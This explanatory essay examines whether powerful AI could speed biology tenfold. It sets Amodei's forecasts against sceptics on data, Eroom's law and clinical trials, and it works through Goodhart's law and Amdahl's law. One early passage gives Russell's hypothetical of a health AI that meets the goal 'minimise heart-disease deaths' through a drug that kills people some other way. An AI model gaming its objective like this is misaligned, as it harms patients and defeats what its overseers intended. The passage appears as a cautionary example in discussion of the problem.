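# Could advanced AI solve human biology, and what should it aim for?

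## What solving human biology means, and why it needs a target

"Solving human biology" means understanding and controlling the human body well enough to prevent or cure most diseases, slow or reverse ageing, and change bodily and mental traits at will. The idea is part of a discussion about powerful AI, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts in most fields, works on its own for long periods and can run in millions of copies. This definition of powerful AI follows *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. He forecasts that such systems would fit fifty to a hundred years of biological progress into five to ten.

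Solving biology, in this sense, has more to do with control than with complete knowledge. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone knew how it worked. The blog Nintil argues that being far from understanding all of biology is not a worry, because scientists may be able to fix particular problems without doing so.

Whether AI could bring about such control and what people should use it for are separate questions. In *If We Succeed*, Stuart Russell (2022) traces this separation to how computer scientists define intelligence. They consider a machine intelligent to the extent that its actions tend to achieve its objectives. This definition doesn't address whether the objectives are good. Russell finds the same division in Aristotle, who held that people deliberate about means and take the end as given.

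Suppose a health ministry had an AI with complete knowledge of human physiology and told it to minimise deaths from heart disease. A drug that killed people in some other way before their hearts failed would count as a success. In remarks published by the Future of Life Institute, Russell compares this kind of error to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for and regretted it. He proposes building machines that start out uncertain about what people want and learn it from their behaviour. That still leaves the question of whose preferences count. For a decision about medical treatment, Russell lists patients, families, doctors, insurers, hospital systems and taxpayers.

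The target of a process of improvement is the outcome people want from it. People can have a target long before they have the means to reach it. Many generations wanted to be rid of smallpox but had no vaccine.

### Three grades of "solved"

Amodei's list of expected advances groups together three different achievements: curing specific diseases, controlling ageing, and setting traits at will. They differ in technical difficulty and also in how much somebody has to decide before the work can start.

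Curing a named disease requires the least judgement about what to aim for. When a child has leukaemia, a cancer of the blood-forming cells, the goal is to get rid of the cancer so the child can grow up. Parents, doctors and insurers can agree on that even if they agree on little else. Some judgement is needed when a treatment only partly works. Amodei notes that the average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has significant side effects. Someone then has to decide whether the extra time is worth the side effects. A complete cure with few side effects would make most of that judgement unnecessary.

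A new drug goes through a set sequence of tests before it reaches patients. In preclinical work, researchers test it in the laboratory and on animals to answer basic safety questions. The developer then applies to a regulator, which in the United States is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for permission to test it on people. According to the FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research, Phase I takes several months and gives the drug to between 20 and 100 people, mainly to learn what dose the body tolerates. Phase II enrols up to several hundred patients with the disease for as long as two years. It gathers more safety data and early signs of an effect, but it is too small to show that the drug helps. Phase III is meant to show whether the drug helps, with 300 to 3,000 patients over one to four years. About 70% of drugs get past Phase I, 33% past Phase II and 25–30% past Phase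 III, so only six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter human trials pass all three phases. The FDA used to expect two large trials before approval, but *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) made one trial plus confirmatory evidence the agency's default. Friends of Cancer Research, an advocacy group, puts the average time from early laboratory discovery to approval at 8.5 years.

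Controlling ageing is a different kind of project, because ageing has no single cause to remove. Biologists generally define ageing as a progressive loss of function in the adult body that makes death increasingly likely. *Ageing as a two-phase process* describes an exponential rise in the risk of dying, in which each added year multiplies the risk by roughly the same factor. Several kinds of damage accumulate: DNA picks up errors, some cells stop dividing but stay in the tissue, the stem cells that replace lost tissue decline, and inflammation becomes chronic. Researchers call such a process a hallmark of ageing if it appears with age, inducing it speeds ageing up, and removing it slows ageing down. The list of hallmarks is still growing, according to *Hematopoietic (stem) cells*, and ageing remains only partly understood. *Aging Hallmarks and Progression and Age-Related Diseases* identifies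 ageing as the key risk factor for cancer, diabetes, heart disease and degenerative brain disease, so progress against ageing would also prevent many specific diseases.

Success is harder to define for ageing. *Selecting Appropriate Clinical Trial Endpoints for Geroscience Trials* (2025) reports on focus groups in which experts, most of them clinically trained, tried to agree on what trials of anti-ageing treatments should measure. Of these experts, 87% agreed that a treatment could act on the biology of ageing, but one participant doubted that the field could agree on how to measure ageing until it agreed on what the word meant. This is a practical problem, because one drug might add ten years of life, most of them frail, while another might lengthen healthspan, the years a person lives in good health, without changing the age of death. Users who told an AI to "slow ageing" would need to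 specify which of these they wanted, since a diagnosis would not settle the goal as it did for the child with leukaemia. Even researchers who want to intervene disagree about the end state. *SENS vs. the hallmarks of aging* (2025) compares two research programmes that both treat ageing as changeable but differ on how much it can change and whether it can be reversed.

Setting traits at will needs the most explicit target. A gene is a stretch of DNA, typically one that carries the instructions for a protein, and people carry slightly different versions of it. Some diseases, such as cystic fibrosis, come from faults in one gene, but most of the traits in question are polygenic. The US National Human Genome Research Institute's *Polygenic Trait* defines a polygenic trait as one influenced by two or more genes, often together with the environment. Thousands of variants influence height. Cancer,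 heart disease and diabetes also have a polygenic component. Researchers predict such a trait by computing a polygenic score. For each variant, they multiply the number of copies a person carries (none, one or two) by the variant's estimated effect, then add up the results.

Because each variant has such a small effect, changing a polygenic trait substantially means changing or selecting many variants at once, and some of them will also affect other traits. Amodei raises this problem about screening embryos for psychiatric illness, where parents could unknowingly select against good traits correlated with the illness. He adds that recent genetic studies suggest scientists may have overstated these correlations.

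Making a healthy man of average height taller would be an enhancement, a change that raises a trait above what health requires. There is no biological reason to prefer 185 centimetres to 175, and his own preference may depend on whether he wants to play basketball or be a jockey. In some settings, height is also partly a positional good, meaning that some of its value comes from being taller than other people. That part of the benefit would vanish if everyone grew by ten centimetres. Even if an AI could produce any height, someone would still have to choose which height to ask for and whether to count the effects on everyone else.

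### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Many targets are slow or awkward to measure. Researchers can't wait sixty years to see whether a treatment for thirty-year-olds lengthens their lives before trying the next one. They therefore use a proxy, a quantity they can measure in place of the target, such as a blood marker in place of survival. A biological marker that a clinical trial accepts as a substitute for how patients feel, function or survive is called a surrogate endpoint. In *The Immortal Killifish Problem*, Ben Moskowitz defends proxies because they let researchers test more ideas in the same time. Researchers can discard weak candidates quickly and save the slow, expensive test for the few that remain.

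Hospital waiting times show how a proxy can go wrong. New Zealand set a six-hour limit on how long patients should stay in its emergency departments. Officials call this limit a target, but in the vocabulary above it is a proxy for the aim, which *Beyond Targets* describes as preventing inappropriately long waits. A hospital can meet the limit by treating people faster. It could also meet it by moving a patient, after five hours and fifty minutes, to another ward where the time no longer counts towards the limit. The recorded figures improve equally in both cases. *Beyond Targets* also notes that studies of such schemes found real improvements alongside the distortions, so the distortions are not a reason for hospitals to stop measuring.

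Goodhart's law is the general tendency of a measure to lose its link with what it measures once people optimise it. The popular wording, "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure", is Keith Hoskin's paraphrase. *Building less-flawed metrics* separates two ideas that the paraphrase blends. Donald Campbell, a social scientist who seems to have noticed the problem first, saw that people exploit the metrics others use to judge them. Charles Goodhart, an economist, was concerned with a more structural problem, that a statistical relationship which held under one set of rules can break down when the rules change.

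Goodhart's version matters more for biology because it applies even when no one cheats. Even if a marker tracks survival well among untreated people, a drug can change the marker without improving survival. A search through millions of candidate drugs that rewards only the marker will tend to find such drugs. How well the marker still tracks survival as the search intensifies depends on the kind of error in the marker, which mathematicians can analyse.

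Medicine needs proxies most for ageing, because the outcomes take so long to arrive. Amodei guesses that the most important requirement for longer lives may be "reliable, non-Goodhart-able biomarkers of human aging". Existing candidates include ageing clocks, which are statistical models that estimate a person's age from molecular data. In *Contextualizing aging clocks and properly describing biological age*, Johnson and Shokhirev (2024) warn against treating a clock's output as the age of the whole body, and note that most surveyed scientists doubt that any single metric can capture ageing. A treatment that turned such a clock back by ten years might have made someone younger in a useful sense, or it might only have altered the molecules used in the clock's estimate.

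### Three disputes

The most public argument is about whether AI could solve human biology. In November 2026, in a video for investors before Anthropic's stock market listing, Amodei said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, replied that curing cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness in ten years is impossible. Several doctors and a biotech executive also objected. In *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back*, Gary Marcus (2026) argued that cancer is more than one thing and will take longer than a decade to eradicate, and he called the promise about mental illness fantasy. As the title indicates, the head of Eli Lilly, one of the largest drug companies, was also a critic. Emilia Javorsky, whom the Center for Humane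 Technology interviewed about her essay on AI and cancer, is sceptical too. Much of the disagreement is about how much a vastly better scientist could speed up work that depends on cells, animals and patients, which all respond at their own pace.

People also disagree about what to aim for. Some, including many doctors, would aim only for health. Others, mostly philosophers and economists, think health matters because it makes lives go better, and would aim directly at welfare. Amodei emphasizes what he calls biological freedom, people's power to choose their own weight, appearance, reproduction and other biological traits, which leaves much of the target to each individual. He concedes that his vision "embodies values and political choices that not everyone will agree with". Still others would put off the larger choices until humanity has thought harder about them. Russell points out that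 preferences change with experience, so a machine that relies on them has to serve either the person of today or the person of ten years' time. A technology that can alter mood and temperament makes this problem worse, because it can change the preferences people would use to judge it.

Even an agreed target might not last. Parents, firms and states compete, and some writers expect that competition to push human traits towards whatever wins, regardless of what anyone intended. Guive Assadi uses "evolutionary future" for a future that competition produces and almost no one would have chosen. Amodei, by contrast, thinks that ruthless competition tends to defeat itself and that fairness, cooperation and autonomy are a winning strategy, citing a novel by Iain M. Banks and an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. Russell leaves the matter open, listing positional goods among the unsolved problems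 even for machines that faithfully serve human preferences.

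## The case that AI could do a century of biology in a decade

The fullest version of the optimists' argument is still the one Amodei published in October 2024. He assumes powerful AI will arrive and asks what would happen to biology in the five to ten years afterward. He thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026, though possibly much later.

### From a virtual biologist to a tenfold speed-up

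Many biologists are sceptical about AI because their field is short of good data, and a program that analyses data can't make the data any better. Amodei replies that he has in mind a "virtual biologist" that does nearly everything a human biologist does, not just data analysis. It would design experiments, run them through laboratory robots or human staff (as a senior scientist directs graduate students), and invent new ways of measuring things. If the existing data were poor, it could collect better data.

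He then argues that very few discoveries, by his estimate perhaps one major one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. Most of them are tools. Genome sequencing, for example, reads out an organism's DNA, and its cost has fallen by several orders of magnitude in a couple of decades. CRISPR lets researchers edit a chosen gene in a living organism. In CAR-T therapy, doctors take immune cells out of a patient, reprogram them to attack a target such as a cancer, and put them back. Tools like these matter so much because researchers can use them on many problems, including ones they don't fully understand.

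Amodei thinks the rate of such discoveries could rise tenfold or more with many more talented, creative researchers. He gives three signs that a shortage of talent limits biology. First, the same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than random search, where long experiments would be the likelier obstacle. Second, many of the discoveries could have come years earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to turn it into a general gene editor. Third, the successful projects were often cheap or began as afterthoughts, so massive funding doesn't explain them.

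Many of these discoveries, perhaps most, don't depend on one another, so millions of AI copies could pursue a large number at once. At ten times the present rate, five to ten years would produce 50 to 100 years of progress. Amodei calls this the "compressed 21st century".

The time experiments take limits how much AI can speed up biology. Suppose a treatment needs six rounds of animal tests, each lasting four months and designed around the results of the last. The series would take two years however clever the designer is, although a large enough laboratory could run a hundred series at once. For this reason, Amodei is very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year, but open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten.

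Amodei also argues that clinical trials are slow largely because they test drugs that barely work. The number of patients a trial needs is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the drug's effect, so a drug with a tenth of the benefit needs about a hundred times as many patients. Treatments with large effects get through trials faster. Regulators approved mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough. If developing a good drug takes about a year and only a few attempts, a decade is long enough. He also hopes that AI will produce better cell and animal models, so that fewer attempts fail in people.

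### Marginal returns to intelligence

Behind these steps is an idea from economics. The marginal return to an input is the extra output that comes from adding a little more of it while everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring another pilot. Amodei suggests asking the same about intelligence: how much does being smarter help with a given task, and how soon? The answer depends on what else the task requires. He lists five limiting factors:

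- **Speed of the outside world.** Cells grow and animals age at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for earlier ones.
- **Need for data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but can't choose between them without more results from accelerators.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so a huge increase in computing power lets anyone predict only slightly further ahead.
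- **Constraints from humans.** Laws, habits and governments restrict what people can do with a good idea.
- **Physical laws.** No amount of intelligence will send a signal faster than light.

In biology he expects speed, data and complexity to matter most, with human constraints becoming important once trials begin.

Because of these limits, he rejects the view that superior intelligence would transform the world in seconds or days. He thinks AI probably will help to build better AI, but the better system would still have to wait for cells to grow. He finds it equally implausible that scarce data or slow institutions would make extra intelligence almost useless. Given time, intelligence can loosen many of the limits. For example, it might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what now takes live animals, or help to reform the trial system. He therefore expects the limits to hold AI back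 heavily at first and less over time.

Amodei names the economist Tyler Cowen as a careful thinker who has raised the more pessimistic possibility. Cowen responded in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) by putting more weight on human imperfections and on existing legal and institutional constraints. They seem to disagree more about how much each factor matters than about which factors exist.

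### What the tenfold figure assumes

The argument gives fairly good reason to think that AI would speed up biology. If even a few important tools could have been discovered earlier but went unnoticed, more good minds would have found them sooner. The argument gives much weaker support for a tenfold speedup, a figure Amodei himself calls a guess.

One assumption is that the rest of biology would speed up as much as the discovery of new tools. Suppose tool discoveries account for half of all progress and speed up tenfold, while the other half continues at its present pace. The overall rate would then be 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 times today's, or about 28 to 55 years of progress in five to ten years. Amodei gets the full factor of ten by arguing that everything else in biology and medicine mostly follows from the tools. Although a gene editor makes thousands of later experiments easier, someone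 still has to run them.

The CRISPR example is also ambiguous. Researchers reported the odd repeated stretches of bacterial DNA in 1987, but nobody knew then what they did. Experiments first showed in 2007 that bacteria use them to fight viruses, and the gene-editing tool followed in 2012. So only about five of the 25 years passed between learning what the system did and putting it to use. A cleverer scientist might have guessed the function sooner, but some of the delay came from waiting for evidence, including enough sequenced viral DNA to compare with the bacterial DNA.

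His other two signs suffer from selection bias. A list of famous discoveries leaves out the gifted people whose cheap side projects failed, so it can't show how often talent is enough. Scientists who make one great discovery also tend to get better laboratories and students, which help them make the next.

Drug development may not be short of ideas. A machine-learning researcher interviewed in Asterisk's *AI After Drug Development* thinks a shortage of interesting early ideas is very rare and the real obstacle is the cost of testing them. This doesn't quite contradict Amodei, whose claim is about tools rather than candidate drugs, but it makes it less obvious that more tools would quickly lead to more cures.

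### The predictions and their grounds

Amodei says his list of expected advances follows no rigorous method and will almost certainly be wrong in its details. Besides biological freedom, the list contains the following:

| Area | What he expects | His grounds | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | Reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infections | Twentieth-century progress; mRNA vaccines that scientists can adapt quickly | Fast-evolving, drug-resistant strains |
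| Cancer | Cases and deaths down by 95% or more | Death rates falling about 2% a year; CAR-T's success in some leukaemias; treatment fitted to each tumour's DNA | Rare, difficult cancers |
| Genetic disease | Prevention of most cases and cures for most existing patients | Better embryo screening; safer successors to CRISPR | Conditions affecting cells throughout the body |
| Alzheimer's disease | Prevention | An unclear cause, which better measuring tools might reveal | Damage already done |
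| Heart disease, diabetes, obesity and others | Better treatment | Heart disease deaths down by over 50%; GLP-1 drugs for obesity and diabetes | He considers most of these easier than cancer |
| Mental illness | Cures for most of it | New drugs, finer measurement of nerve cells, lessons from artificial networks, behavioural therapy | Conditions rooted in the brain's structure |
| Lifespan | About 150 years | The twentieth-century rise; drugs that extend rats' maximum lifespan by 25–50%; turtles that live 200 years | No guarantee that people could then live as long as they want |

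Two of these, cancer and lifespan, rest partly on numerical trends, so they are the easiest to check.

### Checking the cancer trend

If the cancer death rate falls by 2% a year, the share remaining after *n* years is 0.98 to the power *n*, which is 36% after 50 years and 13% after 100. Amodei is right that most cancer deaths would disappear within a century at that pace. But his figure of a 95% reduction would take about 148 years to reach, so a century of progress in a decade would fall short unless AI also improved on the trend.

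The long-run American figures are less favourable still. Shimabukuro (2026) cites the American Cancer Society's estimate that the US cancer death rate has fallen by 34%. The decline began in 1991, so it has averaged about 1.3% a year. A century at that rate would remove roughly 73% of deaths. The society projects 626,140 US cancer deaths in 2026. A 73% cut would leave about 170,000 a year, and a 95% cut would leave about 31,000.

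Part of the past decline also came from people giving up smoking, which no laboratory tool can repeat. Amodei's 95% figure depends on both the trend and drugs that don't exist yet, which he hopes will catch cancers before they grow.

### Checking the lifespan trend

Life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the twentieth century, so Amodei considers another doubling, to about 150, to be "on trend". This assumes that life expectancy will grow by the same ratio again, whereas growth by the same number of years would bring it to 110.

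The bigger difficulty is that life expectancy at birth is an average that includes children who die young. If 35 of 100 children die at age one and the other 65 live to 61, the average is 40. If medicine saves those 35 children and they also live to 61, the average rises to 61, although no adult lives longer than before.

US life expectancy at birth already rose by about 30 years between 1900 and 2000, according to US life tables, while remaining life expectancy at 65 rose only from about 12 years to about 18. Much of the gain at birth came from fewer small children dying of infections. OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (2026) notes that infections caused about a third of all US deaths in 1900, with pneumonia, tuberculosis and diarrhoeal disease the leading killers. Most children in rich countries now survive, so preventing child deaths there can add little more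 to life expectancy.

Curing the diseases of old age wouldn't be enough to reach 150 either; a treatment would have to slow ageing itself. An adult's risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years, so halving the risk at every adult age would give each person the risk of someone eight years younger and add only about eight years of life. Adding 75 years this way would mean cutting the risk more than 600-fold.

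Amodei accepts much of this. He says the earlier gains came mostly from preventing childhood deaths and slowing ageing would need different methods. He trusts the trend anyway because, he argues, smooth trends in anything complex always come from adding up very different components. That may be reasonable when the components are numerous and replaceable, but here a large share of the gains came from one component, the survival of children, which can't produce gains of that size again.

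The animal evidence is more relevant, but it doesn't show that people could live to 150. If the rat results carried over fully to people, a lifespan of 75 years would increase to between 94 and 113. The turtles show that an animal with a backbone can live for two centuries, but not how to make a human live that long. Amodei also points out that people might double the human lifespan within the decade without knowing it, since nobody would yet have lived that long.

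### Restatements and other forecasts

In January 2026, Amodei predicted that AI as capable as all humans would arrive within two years (Fortune, 2026). If it arrived in early 2028, the next five to ten years would end between 2033 and 2038.

In August, Dario Amodei wrote a long post about public distrust of AI. He thought the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world" (Ma, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*). He wrote that actually curing cancer would work, whereas people would probably dismiss an advertisement about AI curing it as deceptive. He mentioned "early glimmers" of results in biology. Later that month, The News International's *Anthropic's CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could cure most diseases* (2026) reported his forecast that AI could help cure most human diseases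 within five to ten years.

Amodei repeated those dates on 23 September, after Anthropic's model Claude found a possible new gene-editing mechanism (Mion 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*). The company's experts don't know what the new enzyme system does (Bassi 2026, *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*). The Chinese news portal Sina (2026) reported that Amodei made his forecast conditional on AI being used at every stage of biomedical research and development.

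The dates have hardly changed since 2024, when Amodei wrote that, on an aggressive timeline, everything on his list might happen in seven to twelve years, or between 2031 and 2036. Five to ten years from September 2026 gives the same range. The wording has become stronger, however. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) points out that the original timeline depended on powerful AI arriving and that the goals differed from disease to disease. The goal for heart disease was only better treatment, but the November video for investors included it among the four illnesses that would become relics of the past. Constantin reports that the founders' letter to the same investors was more careful, referring to "potentially curing" such diseases.

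Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind and shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure program AlphaFold, has made a similar forecast on simpler grounds. He told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that designing a single drug takes ten years and billions of dollars on average, and that AI might reduce this to months or even weeks. He thought the end of disease was within reach, maybe in the next decade or so. Amodei's argument is about inventing the tools that make new kinds of treatment possible, whereas Hassabis's is about designing drugs faster, and those drugs would still have to go through trials.

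Some scientists who use AI are nearly as hopeful. Joseph Powell of the Garvan Institute in Sydney said in a customer interview published by Anthropic that he is confident most of today's diseases will have effective treatments by the time his son, now in primary school, is an adult. That timescale is similar to Amodei's, but an effective treatment is a lower bar than a cure. Marc Tessier-Lavigne, who runs the AI drug company Xaira, expects AI to open up targets that drugs can't yet reach, but he told SynBioBeta in *Anthropic Is Hiring Biologists, Building Wet Labs, and Betting Big* that he doesn't expect a finished drug candidate at the push of a button anytime soon.

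All of these people work with AI or sell it, so their views are a poor guide to what biologists in general expect. They also disagree about what is holding progress back. Fidji Simo, a co-founder of the data company ChronicleBio, is optimistic about cancer because decades of investment have produced large datasets on tumours and patients. She says in Webull's *ChronicleBio Cofounder Fidji Simo Says AI Could Transform Disease Treatment* that much of this groundwork is missing for complex chronic diseases, and in many areas she considers the lack of suitable data a bigger obstacle than regulation.

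## The case that experiments, data and trials set the pace

Many sceptics begin with Simo's complaint about missing data. They generally accept that AI will become very good at reasoning about biology, but doubt that a lack of good reasoning is what keeps cures from patients.

### Data that nobody has collected

Javorsky, a physician who directs the Futures Program at the Future of Life Institute, told the Center for Humane Technology that AlphaFold's success owed as much to data as to AI. Scientists had spent decades depositing the sequences and measured structures of proteins in the public Protein Data Bank, so AlphaFold could learn from many proteins whose structures were already known. Cancer researchers have nothing comparable. Javorsky said the United States lacks even a shared national database of the genetic results and scans that clinics already collect.

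Chatbots had the same kind of head start, because they learned from billions of real examples of human writing and people could judge their answers in seconds. No similar collection of detailed records shows how human bodies change over a lifetime, and privacy laws make one hard to assemble. Reading every biology paper would not fill the gap, because each paper reports only the few things the researchers chose to measure. Feedback is also slow, since checking whether a drug does harm after ten years means following patients for that long.

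Spending more money doesn't speed up some measurements. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, told the news site Transformer that there is no practical way to scale up measurements of how long primates live. A company that bought a thousand monkeys instead of fifty would get a more precise answer, but it would still have to wait for them to age. Tumours are hard to track for a different reason, which is that measuring what is in a cell kills it. A biopsy therefore captures one moment and can't show how those same cells would have gone on to resist a drug.

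Even routine laboratory work takes time. Niko McCarty writes in *Levers for Biological Progress* that copying a piece of DNA and inserting it into cells can take up to a week. Human cells divide only about once a day. Researchers could shorten some of these waits, for example by replacing the standard laboratory bacterium, which doubles every 20 minutes, with a salt marsh species that doubles every 9.4 minutes. Other delays are hard to foresee. One London laboratory took six months to discover that a chemical leaching from a rubber gasket was spoiling an experiment.

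An accurate simulation of the body would avoid much of this waiting. Javorsky doubts that AI can build one from first principles, because biology has no equivalent of the known laws of physics. McCarty, who hopes to see a simulated cell in his lifetime, points out that biologists can't yet predict whether a bacterium will make a working protein from a given plant gene, so they have to try it. Building the simulation would therefore require many of the slow experiments it was supposed to replace.

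### Better tools, fewer drugs per dollar

Javorsky also argues from history. She says biology already has more trained scientists than it can equip, and that knowledge has grown enormously while approvals of new treatments have stayed flat. Two of her supporting claims are weak. In clarifications to the Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer* (2026), the producers noted that the source for her claim that medical knowledge doubles every 73 days gives no method for the figure. She had also said that no one had yet cured a complex chronic disease, but the producers noted that doctors can cure hepatitis C and some leukaemias.

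Her broader point has better support. In 2012 Jack Scannell, a drug-industry analyst, reported that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950. He called the trend Eroom's law, reversing the spelling of "Moore" in Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Over the sixty years to 2010, halving at that rate amounts to a roughly hundredfold fall. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) similarly puts the rise in the inflation-adjusted cost per new drug at nearly a hundredfold.

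Meanwhile, the tools improved greatly. Each chemist became able to make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year, DNA sequencing became over a billion times faster, and the cost of testing a library of compounds against a protein fell tenfold. This is awkward for Amodei, who expects new tools to bring most of the progress.

However, Eroom's law doesn't show that the tools were useless. In Lubroth's *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, Scannell still broadly stands by the four causes he named in 2012. The first three are that new drugs have to beat a growing stock of good, cheap old ones, that regulators grew more cautious after scandals such as thalidomide, and that companies got used to solving problems by spending more. The fourth, the only one that concerns the tools themselves, is that researchers overestimated how much molecular biology and mass screening would improve a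 drug's chances in people.

Scannell also says that output per dollar stopped declining around 2010 and has stayed roughly flat since. The statement in OpenAI's policy paper that drug development costs "roughly double every nine years" is therefore out of date, but there has been no clear upturn so far.

### Why a slightly better model is worth so much

In later work, Scannell tries to explain why results got worse while the tools improved so much. Before testing a drug in people, researchers test it in a disease model, such as a mouse with a tumour or a dish of diseased cells. The model's predictive validity is the correlation between its scores for a range of candidate drugs and how useful those drugs would be to patients. A validity of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means the scores are worthless.

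Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 drug candidates and picks the one with the best score. If scores and true usefulness both follow a bell curve, the best score will be about 3.24 standard deviations (a measure of spread) above average. The chosen drug's expected usefulness is this number multiplied by the test's validity, which is the correlation between scores and true usefulness. With a validity of 0.5, the expected usefulness is 1.62 standard deviations above average. Testing 10,000 candidates raises the best score only to 3.85 and the expected usefulness to 1.93. Testing the original 1,000 with a validity of 0.6 gives 1.94.

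In this example, a small improvement in the model helps as much as testing ten times as many candidates. For a laboratory that already tests a million candidates, the same improvement would help as much as testing about 200 times as many, because the best score rises more and more slowly as the number of candidates grows. Scannell and Bosley got similar results from a fuller model of drug research, in which a change of 0.1 could offset a tenfold and sometimes a hundredfold change in the number of candidates tested.

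They suggest that the average validity of the models in use has fallen because researchers stop using good models once these have led to good drugs. Models of stomach acid led to safe, effective drugs, after which there was little reason to develop more. Models that failed to produce good drugs, such as some cancer cell lines, stayed in use for decades. *Predictive validity in drug discovery*, by Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, reports that researchers around 1930 found more useful antibiotics by testing a few hundred compounds in infected animals than their successors did around 2000 by testing some ten million against isolated bacterial targets.

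This argument suggests that AI could help by inventing better laboratory models of disease. Hepatitis C drugs that act directly on the virus became practical only after scientists got its genetic material to copy itself reliably in cultured cells. If AI invented many more models as good as that cell culture, the effect could be very large, and Amodei hopes for better cell and animal models. If AI only searched faster using existing models, Scannell expects it to increase "the number of wrong answers you can generate per second". But nobody can measure a model's validity well until a range of drugs has been tested in people.

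### The arithmetic of a partial speed-up

Suppose AI speeds up a share *s* of a project's time by a factor of *k*. The rest, 1 − *s*, takes as long as before, so the whole project goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*).

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. A ten-year project might consist of six years of design, analysis and paperwork and four years of waiting for cells, animals or patients, so *s* is 0.6. If AI does the design, analysis and paperwork 100 times faster, those six years shrink to about three weeks, but the project still takes just over four years, a speed-up of about 2.5 times. Making the AI a million times faster would barely change this, since the four years of waiting would remain.

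The formula assumes that a better scientist would do the same experiments. Amodei expects a better scientist to need fewer. If the four years of waiting consist of four one-year rounds, each planned from the results of the last, cutting the number of rounds has a much larger effect than thinking faster:

| Rounds of experiment | Total time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.06 years | 2.5 times |
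| 2 | 2.06 years | 4.9 times |
| 1 | 1.06 years | 9.4 times |

To get close to Amodei's factor of ten for this project, AI would have to get the design right almost at the first attempt.

There is some evidence that good predictions can replace experiments, at least early on. In *DrugGym*, a simulation of drug discovery, a simulated research programme had enough money to make 200 molecules. It succeeded 7% of the time with no way of screening molecules beforehand, and 73% of the time when it could score 20 molecules by computer for each one it tested. But the programmers chose how accurate the scores were, and it is uncertain how accurate they would be for a real disease.

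Running more projects in parallel doesn't shorten any one of them, but four times as many projects, each 2.5 times faster, would produce ten times as many results a year. Amodei's forecast is about the progress of the whole field, so the full tenfold gain supports it where projects are independent. Running projects in parallel doesn't help when each depends on the one before, so three such projects in a row would still take twelve years.

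Companies can also test drugs in parallel instead of waiting for each one to fail before starting the next trial. If each drug has a 10% chance of working, testing 22 at once gives a 90% chance of at least one success. This assumes that the drugs fail for unrelated reasons. If all 22 rest on the same mistaken theory of Alzheimer's, they will probably all fail. Testing 22 drugs at once also takes 22 times as many patients as testing one, and Javorsky objects that AI can produce more molecules but not more patients or tumour samples.

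### What trials are for

In an interview early in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Amodei that most clinical trials fail because the drug doesn't work. Amodei speculated that trials of better drugs would be much faster, perhaps taking one year. In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Ruxandra Teslo replied that Amodei had conflated a trial's chance of success with its speed. Teslo has a doctorate in genomics and co-founded a project to make trials easier to run.

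A better drug is more likely to succeed in a trial, but running the trial still takes time, because researchers have to recruit patients, satisfy regulators, ship samples and wait for the disease to take its course. If patients have to take a drug for three years, the trial will last at least three years, whether the company thinks the drug has a 10% or a 95% chance of working.

Teslo also distinguishes large Phase III trials, which mainly confirm that a drug works and is safe, from small early trials, which mainly teach researchers how the drug and the disease behave in a human body. Trials might become a formality for drugs that are almost certain to work, but Teslo thinks AI systems won't get close to that certainty without much more data from people, because they now learn mostly from cells and animals. Those data come from trials, which are slow at present.

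Teslo's *Clinic-in-the-Loop* uses CAR-T therapy to show how researchers can learn from a trial. The first CAR-T cells killed cancer cells well in the laboratory but had no lasting effect in patients. In studies that mostly enrolled fewer than ten people, researchers measured the cells' DNA in the blood and found that the cells arrived, attacked the cancer and then died off. Immunologists already knew that such cells need a second activating signal to persist. A team at the University of Pennsylvania added that signal and reported in 2011 that the new cells had multiplied more than a thousandfold and lasted for months. In a later trial, 82% of children and young adults with a relapsed leukaemia went into complete remission.

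Amodei could use the same history to argue that, if immunologists had known about the second signal for decades, a better scientist might have included it from the start and saved a round of trials. But even the team was surprised that such a small dose worked, so a brilliant designer would still have had to treat someone to find that out.

### Osteoporosis: good drugs, slow proof

Teslo's main example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens the bones, mostly in women after the menopause. Researchers have an unusually good animal model for it. When they remove a rat's ovaries, the rat loses bone much as women do after the menopause, and its response to a drug predicts theirs. Teslo reports that 83.7% of Phase III trials for osteoporosis succeed, compared with an average of 57.8% for all diseases. (The FDA's public guide gives a much lower average.) The field already has drug candidates that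 usually work, which is what optimists hope AI will provide for other diseases.

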